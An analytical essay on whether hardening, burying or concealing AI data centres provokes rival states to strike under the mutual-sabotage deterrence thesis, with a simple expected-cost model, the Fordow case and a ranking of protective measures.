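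Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that relying on constant threats to strike first reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side being able to hit back after a first strike. He therefore recommends that states hide, disperse and harden their AI systems, so that a surprise attack would gain the attacker little.

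Both sides of this debate are partly right about the history. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty left cities exposed, but it still allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to protect their missiles in concrete silos and submarines. One of the two areas it originally let each country defend was a field of missile silos. Protecting weapons meant only for retaliation made a first strike pointless, whereas protecting a whole population might have made one tempting.

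Which analogy fits AI therefore depends on what the data centre is for. If its chips run banking, hospital and defence systems, protecting it resembles hardening a silo, because the owner becomes harder to disable but gains no new way to attack. If the chips are training a system that could disarm other countries, protection looks more like missile defence. Large sites can do either job and look the same from outside. A treaty could partly solve this problem by limiting the size of sites. An underground site of a few megawatts is enough for many military systems but far too small to train a leading model, so a rival could tolerate it.

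The later history of missile defence is also somewhat reassuring. President Reagan's 1983 plan for a shield in space alarmed Moscow, but the Soviet Union did not attack before the Americans could build it. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and Russia responded over the following years with new missiles designed to get past defences. In both cases the protection led to more weapons and worse relations but not to war, because the rival feared nuclear retaliation.

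### Red lines and visibility

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy list what made nuclear deterrence effective and find most of it missing from MAIM. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, so a leading state can always take one more without giving its rival an obvious moment to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion would be such a moment. They add that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested how devastating it would have to be. But Wildeford and Delaney use the same American policy to argue that China would not dare to sabotage an American project. If vague nuclear threats do deter cyberattacks, they also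 protect the data centres that must be vulnerable for MAIM to work.

The speed of a recursion also matters. David Abecassis, one of the researchers behind the draft AI treaty that borrows the wording of the ABM Treaty, argues that it could take only days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. If Abecassis is right, a rival would have to act earlier, perhaps when it saw a very large data centre being built, and many honest projects would meet that threshold. Delaney thinks the thesis works best between the extremes, because a very fast recursion would take China by surprise and a very slow one might never give the United States a lead worth attacking over.

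A rival also has to know what a project is doing. Satellites can show a data center's buildings and chillers but not what its chips are computing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) therefore argues that MAIM relies on observation that is harder than its supporters admit. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence services already spy on rival technology, and that security at most AI developers is lax enough to let them succeed. That was a fair description in 2025, but developers are now trying to keep those spies out, and Anthropic has delayed a training run to do so. If developers succeed, rivals will know less about each project and have more reason to assume the worst.

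### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would work reliably. An owner can rebuild a data centre, move the training run, or spread it over several sites. RAND published its first response to the thesis, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), within days of the paper. In Mazarr's summary of their view, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

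A rival might need to disable only one or two sites to delay one developer's largest training run, and the attacks on Amazon and Yandex suggest that the buildings could be out of use for months. Stopping a whole country's AI development is much harder. Destroying all five American sites described at the start would remove only about an eighth of the world's AI compute. Continuing the same training run at the remaining sites would depend on methods that nobody has publicly proven for the largest models.

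Rehman and colleagues also ask why the threat should stop anyone. A state that gives up its project loses it, and a state that carries on and suffers sabotage loses it too, so it may as well carry on. A little algebra shows when they are right. Let V be the value of winning the race, D the harm an attack would do beyond the loss of the project, and s the chance that the attack works. Racing is better than giving up when

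(1 − s) × V > s × D.

If an attack would only stop the project, D (the extra harm it does to the state) is close to zero and racing always pays. If D is substantial and s (the chance that an attack succeeds) is 80%, racing pays only when the prize is worth more than four times the extra harm. If the state then hardens its sites and cuts s to 30%, racing pays when the prize is worth more than about 43% of the extra harm. Supporters of MAIM have a point here, because protection makes a dangerous race more attractive to the state that runs it.

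Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might race despite threats of sabotage, but say the threats would still slow it down by making it spend money and time on protection, and would push it towards less risky methods. They also reject the complaint by Rehman and colleagues that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", because they see the state seeking total dominance as the aggressor. Many governments would disagree, because training AI models is an ordinary commercial activity and bombing another country's data centres was almost unthinkable until the wars of 2026. Delaney suggests that an attack on American AI sites would seem less outlandish if fighting over Taiwan had already begun.

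### Fear of a rival's breakthrough

Much of the disagreement concerns whether superintelligence would let one state dominate the rest. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, James Fearon argues that it would not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, because nobody could test such an attack realistically and the defender could use decoys, keep its launch systems off any network and find other ways to deliver warheads. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one side gains control. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) likewise sees a great deal of hype in claims about AI and deterrence.

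They may well be right, but Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that even if a disarming first strike is technically impossible, the fear that a rival is close to achieving one could lead a government to attack. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, warns there of an "imperative to strike first". Mazarr says that neither American nor Chinese officials seem to think this way now, though he accepts that a sudden breakthrough could change their minds.

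The critics mostly recommend some mixture of protection and reassurance. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States hardens its sites, conceals its progress and promises massive retaliation. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. Mazarr proposes a less confrontational approach, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, monitor each other's progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and make their infrastructure resilient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience and ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They present their strategy as a plan neither to win the race nor to slow it.

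An owner who follows such advice is still vulnerable during construction. The promises of restraint that Mazarr proposes would help if each government believed the other's, but he admits that the two trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

### An illustration of when to strike

Published formal work on the AI race does not settle whether protection makes attack more likely. RAND has built a mathematical model in which countries choose whether to accelerate AI development, weighing the benefit of being first against the risks. According to RAND, this choice could be a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race although both would be better off holding back. The model covers how fast countries build AI, but not when they would attack.

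A simple example can show how timing affects the decision. Its numbers are invented. A rival suspects that a project is a bid for dominance but is not sure. It can strike now, or it can wait until it knows and strike only if the threat is real. Let:

- q be the chance that the threat is real;
- L be the rival's loss if the project succeeds;
- K be the cost of striking, including any retaliation;
- s₀ be the chance that a strike works now, and s₁ the chance that it works later.

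If the rival strikes now, it pays K for certain and still suffers the loss if the threat is real and the strike fails. Its expected cost is

K + q × (1 − s₀) × L.

If it waits, it pays only when the threat turns out to be real, so its expected cost is

q × [K + (1 − s₁) × L].

Striking now is cheaper when

K × (1 − q) < q × L × (s₀ − s₁).

The left side is the cost of attacking a project that turns out to be harmless, multiplied by the chance of that mistake. The right side is what the rival loses by giving up its better chance of success. The comparison assumes a later strike would still be worth making, which requires K to be below s₁ × L.

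If q = 0.2, s₀ = 0.8 and s₁ = 0.3, the rival should strike now when K is below 0.125L, an eighth of the loss it fears. If protection does not change over time, s₀ equals s₁, so the threshold is zero and waiting is always better. The table varies only s₁, the chance that a later strike works.

| Chance that a later strike works | Rival strikes now if K is below |
|---|---|
| 80%, no new protection | Never |
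| 60% | 5% of L |
| 30% | 12.5% of L |
| 16% or less | 16% of L |

The last row shows that the incentive to attack today stops growing once protection is good enough. The rival then no longer expects to strike later, so it must choose between attacking today and living with the threat, and strengthening the site further doesn't make attacking today more tempting. An owner who has decided to build fairly good protection, even though it provokes a rival, may therefore as well build very good protection.

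A small difference in K can decide whether protection helps or harms the owner. Suppose K is 10% of L.

| State of the site | What the rival does | Chance of attack | Chance the site is disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never protected | Waits, strikes if the threat is real | 20% | 16% |
| Protection under construction in plain view | Strikes at once | 100% | 80% |
| Protection already complete | Waits, strikes if the threat is real | 20% | 6% |

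If K were 15% of L instead, the rival would wait even during construction, and the middle row would match the bottom one. A credible threat of retaliation that raised K this much would therefore keep construction from provoking an attack. This is the best argument for the combination that Wildeford and Delaney describe. Like other threats of punishment, the threat of retaliation is much weaker against covert sabotage.

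The risk of attack also depends on how quickly the owner builds the protection and how soon the rival learns the truth. Suppose that the chance of a successful strike falls steadily from 80% to 30% over three years of digging, and that the rival will know the truth in six months. Waiting would lower its chance of success by only about eight percentage points, so it should strike now only if K is below about 2% of L. If the owner could finish in three months, waiting would lower the chance by the full 50 points. Fast construction gives a rival less time to organise an attack but a stronger reason to make one. Anything that lets the rival learn the truth sooner reduces the danger, which is an argument for the monitoring tools described earlier. In the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the long period of uncertainty before powerful AI arrives is more dangerous than its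 arrival, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage disagrees, because racing makes companies cut corners on safety.

The example leaves out the choice between kinds of attack. A rival that knows the threat is real might choose between sabotage, with a 60% chance of success and a cost of 5% of L, and missiles, with an 80% chance and a cost of 40% of L. Sabotage is worth 0.55L to the rival and missiles are worth 0.40L, so it chooses sabotage. If the owner improves its network security until sabotage works only 10% of the time, sabotage is worth only 0.05L and the rival chooses missiles. If the owner also hardens the building until missiles work only 30% of the time, missiles cost more than they gain, and the rival's best option is sabotage with a 10% chance of success.

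Delaney points out that someone who prefers MAIM to a race could oppose RAND's level 5 security because a rival that can hack a project has less need to bomb it. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly expect that a country such as Russia, with little AI of its own, might prefer war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' models. But a developer that leaves its systems weak enough for Beijing to hack cannot control who else hacks them.

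Delaney also lists remote sites among the measures that fit MAIM, because an attack there would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war. In the example, fewer deaths mean a smaller K, which makes an early attack more tempting. A supporter of MAIM could accept that in order to keep any attack limited, but the site's owner may not.

The model also treats the damage from a successful strike as permanent. If the owner rebuilds, so that a strike removes only half of the feared loss, the threshold in the main example halves to about 6% of L.

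### Fordow

Iran's Fordow plant is the best-known case of a state burying a strategic site while its enemies considered attacking it. Iran built the uranium enrichment plant in tunnels under a mountain near Qom, beneath 80 to 90 metres of rock by most estimates. The American, British and French governments revealed it in September 2009, days after Iran told the IAEA that it existed. Iran said it wanted a backup in case of an attack on its main plant at Natanz. President Obama said the size and layout of Fordow did not fit a peaceful programme. Iran designed it for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for roughly one bomb a year.

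In 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was about to enter a "zone of immunity", in which Israeli bombs could no longer do enough damage. His reasoning matches the example almost exactly, with s₁ close to zero for Israel. Yet Israel did not attack. It would have faced retaliation by Iran and its allies, and the US government opposed a strike. Israel also had reason to think the Americans could act later if necessary.

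The Americans could wait because their chance of success was rising. After 2009 the US military kept improving and testing a bomb of about 13.6 tonnes, the heaviest of its kind, with Fordow as an obvious target. The example, by contrast, assumes that protection improves while weapons stay the same. If weapons improve faster than protection, the later chance of success (s₁) exceeds the current one (s₀), and waiting becomes even better for the attacker.

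Diplomacy also reduced the fear. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed not to enrich uranium at Fordow for 15 years and to let inspectors verify this. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow in 2019. By late 2022 it was enriching uranium there to 60%, close to weapons grade.

By the time Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, its strikes in October 2024 had damaged Iran's air defences, and Iran's ally Hezbollah had lost much of its strength. Israel therefore had an unusually good chance of success, which would have shrunk as Iran repaired its air defences. That fits the logic of preventive attack, but the pressure to act soon did not come from the burial of the Fordow plant, which had been underground for well over a decade. On 22 June American bombers dropped 12 heavy bombs on Fordow, aiming at its ventilation shafts.

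The result is still uncertain. A leaked early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's programme at months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026.

Fordow does not show that burial invites attack, since it was bombed almost 16 years after it was revealed. Unprotected sites were attacked too. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007. Both stood in the open and were easy to destroy, and their owners could do little in return. Burial clearly damaged trust, however. Fordow's depth and secrecy convinced many governments that Iran wanted a weapon, and Iran then had to accept special restrictions on the site to get the 2015 nuclear deal.

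Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison supports their claim that a powerful state will act against a project it fears. It also shows the weaknesses their critics describe, since the attackers disagreed about how much they had achieved and were at war with Iran again within nine months. The case is also a poor guide to the United States and China because Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas an attack on either of those two would risk nuclear war, so K would be vastly higher. Neither country could hide a gigawatt data centre inside a mountain, as Iran did with a few thousand centrifuges, because the cooling equipment must stay outside.

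### Ranking the hedges

When an owner hardens its infrastructure, a rival will ask why, and the answer changes its estimate of q, the chance that the project aims at dominance. Suppose the rival starts at 20%. If 90% of projects that aim at dominance would move underground but only 30% of ordinary ones would, learning that a project is moving underground raises the estimate to 43%. If 80% of ordinary projects would also move because their owners fear drones, the estimate rises only to 22%. The 2026 attacks gave owners near a war an innocent reason for almost every kind of hardening, but owners in Nevada or Inner Mongolia have a weaker one.

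Hendrycks and Khoja treat hardening as evidence of belligerent intent when the owner has also refused demands for transparency and negotiation. A rival learns more about the owner's intent from the refusal than from the hardening.

The table ranks the hedges from least to most likely to look like preparation for dominance. The ranking is a judgement based on whether a hedge mainly protects existing services or a future model, whether it hides anything, and whether ordinary owners also use it.

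| Rank | Hedge | How a suspicious rival could read it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Backup monitors and tamper-evident devices that outsiders can check | Willingness to be watched |
| 2 | Backups and spare capacity for everyday services | Ordinary insurance |
| 3 | Nets, screens and short-range drone defences | Fear of drones |
| 4 | Home-made chips and stockpiles | Escape from sanctions, perhaps before a confrontation |
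| 5 | Vetting and network security against ordinary state hackers (RAND levels 3–4) | Protection of trade secrets |
| 6 | Threats of severe retaliation | A shield for a race |
| 7 | Training one model across many distant sites | A run that nobody can stop |
| 8 | Level 5 security at training sites | Something to hide from intelligence services |
| 9 | Burial or missile defence of a large, declared training site | Preparation to survive an attack |
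| 10 | A concealed training site | A secret bid for dominance |

Monitoring is the protection least likely to provoke an attack, but only if the other side can use it or at least check it. An off switch that one government builds into chips it sells abroad protects that government's control, and China's reaction to the H20 chip shows how threatening a buyer can find even the suspicion of one. Backups for services are almost as unlikely to provoke an attack, because a spare copy of a land register doesn't speed up the development of the next AI model. However, a developer's spare chips can also train models, so a rival might want to know how many are actually being kept in reserve.

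Drone nets carry a relatively low risk of provoking an attack, partly because a rival with cruise missiles can still disable the site almost as easily. The owner can also put the nets up before anyone has time to worry about them. Making chips domestically weakens sanctions but leaves data centres as exposed as before. Suddenly stockpiling chips is more alarming than shifting steadily to domestic suppliers, because a country might store several years' worth before starting a war that it expects to cut off its imports.

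Threats of retaliation belong in the middle of the list. A promise to respond to attacks on critical infrastructure is normal, and a government can soften it at a summit. But a supporter of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article thought a specific promise of massive retaliation for any interference with a training run, which they called "effective hardening", was plausible but destabilising.

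Distributed training ranks seventh because a rival that could have stopped a run by disabling one site would have to disable many, and might decide to act before training is spread out. It could easily rank lower, since companies already want it for commercial reasons, such as using power wherever it is available, and the sites remain visible. Level 5 security ranks higher because it keeps a rival from seeing the work as well as from reaching it. The design RAND has described for running finished models is less worrying than the same precautions around training, since the model already exists.

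Burying a data centre is among the protective measures most likely to provoke an attack, because nobody takes on years of construction at this scale without a strong reason. The construction period also gives a rival plenty of time to strike. A commenter defending MAIM suggested that a state could threaten to sabotage anyone who tried to build a large underground data centre. The owner would then face the threat before the bunker offered any protection.

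Concealment is the riskiest form of protection because discovery gives a rival several reasons to attack at once. A rival that doesn't know about a site has no reason to strike it early, so the site is safe while it stays secret. If the secret leaks halfway through construction, the rival learns that the project exists, that the owner lied about it, and that attacking now is better than waiting.

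Owners can reduce these risks without giving up protection. They can announce what they are building and why, harden hospital and banking services before training clusters, and let a rival's inspectors verify which facilities are which. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, think AI arms control is difficult because military and civilian uses look so alike. They propose that leading states and companies agree on visible differences, such as distinct hardware for military systems. A similar rule for data centres would let a government put its emergency services underground without leaving its neighbours unsure what else is there.
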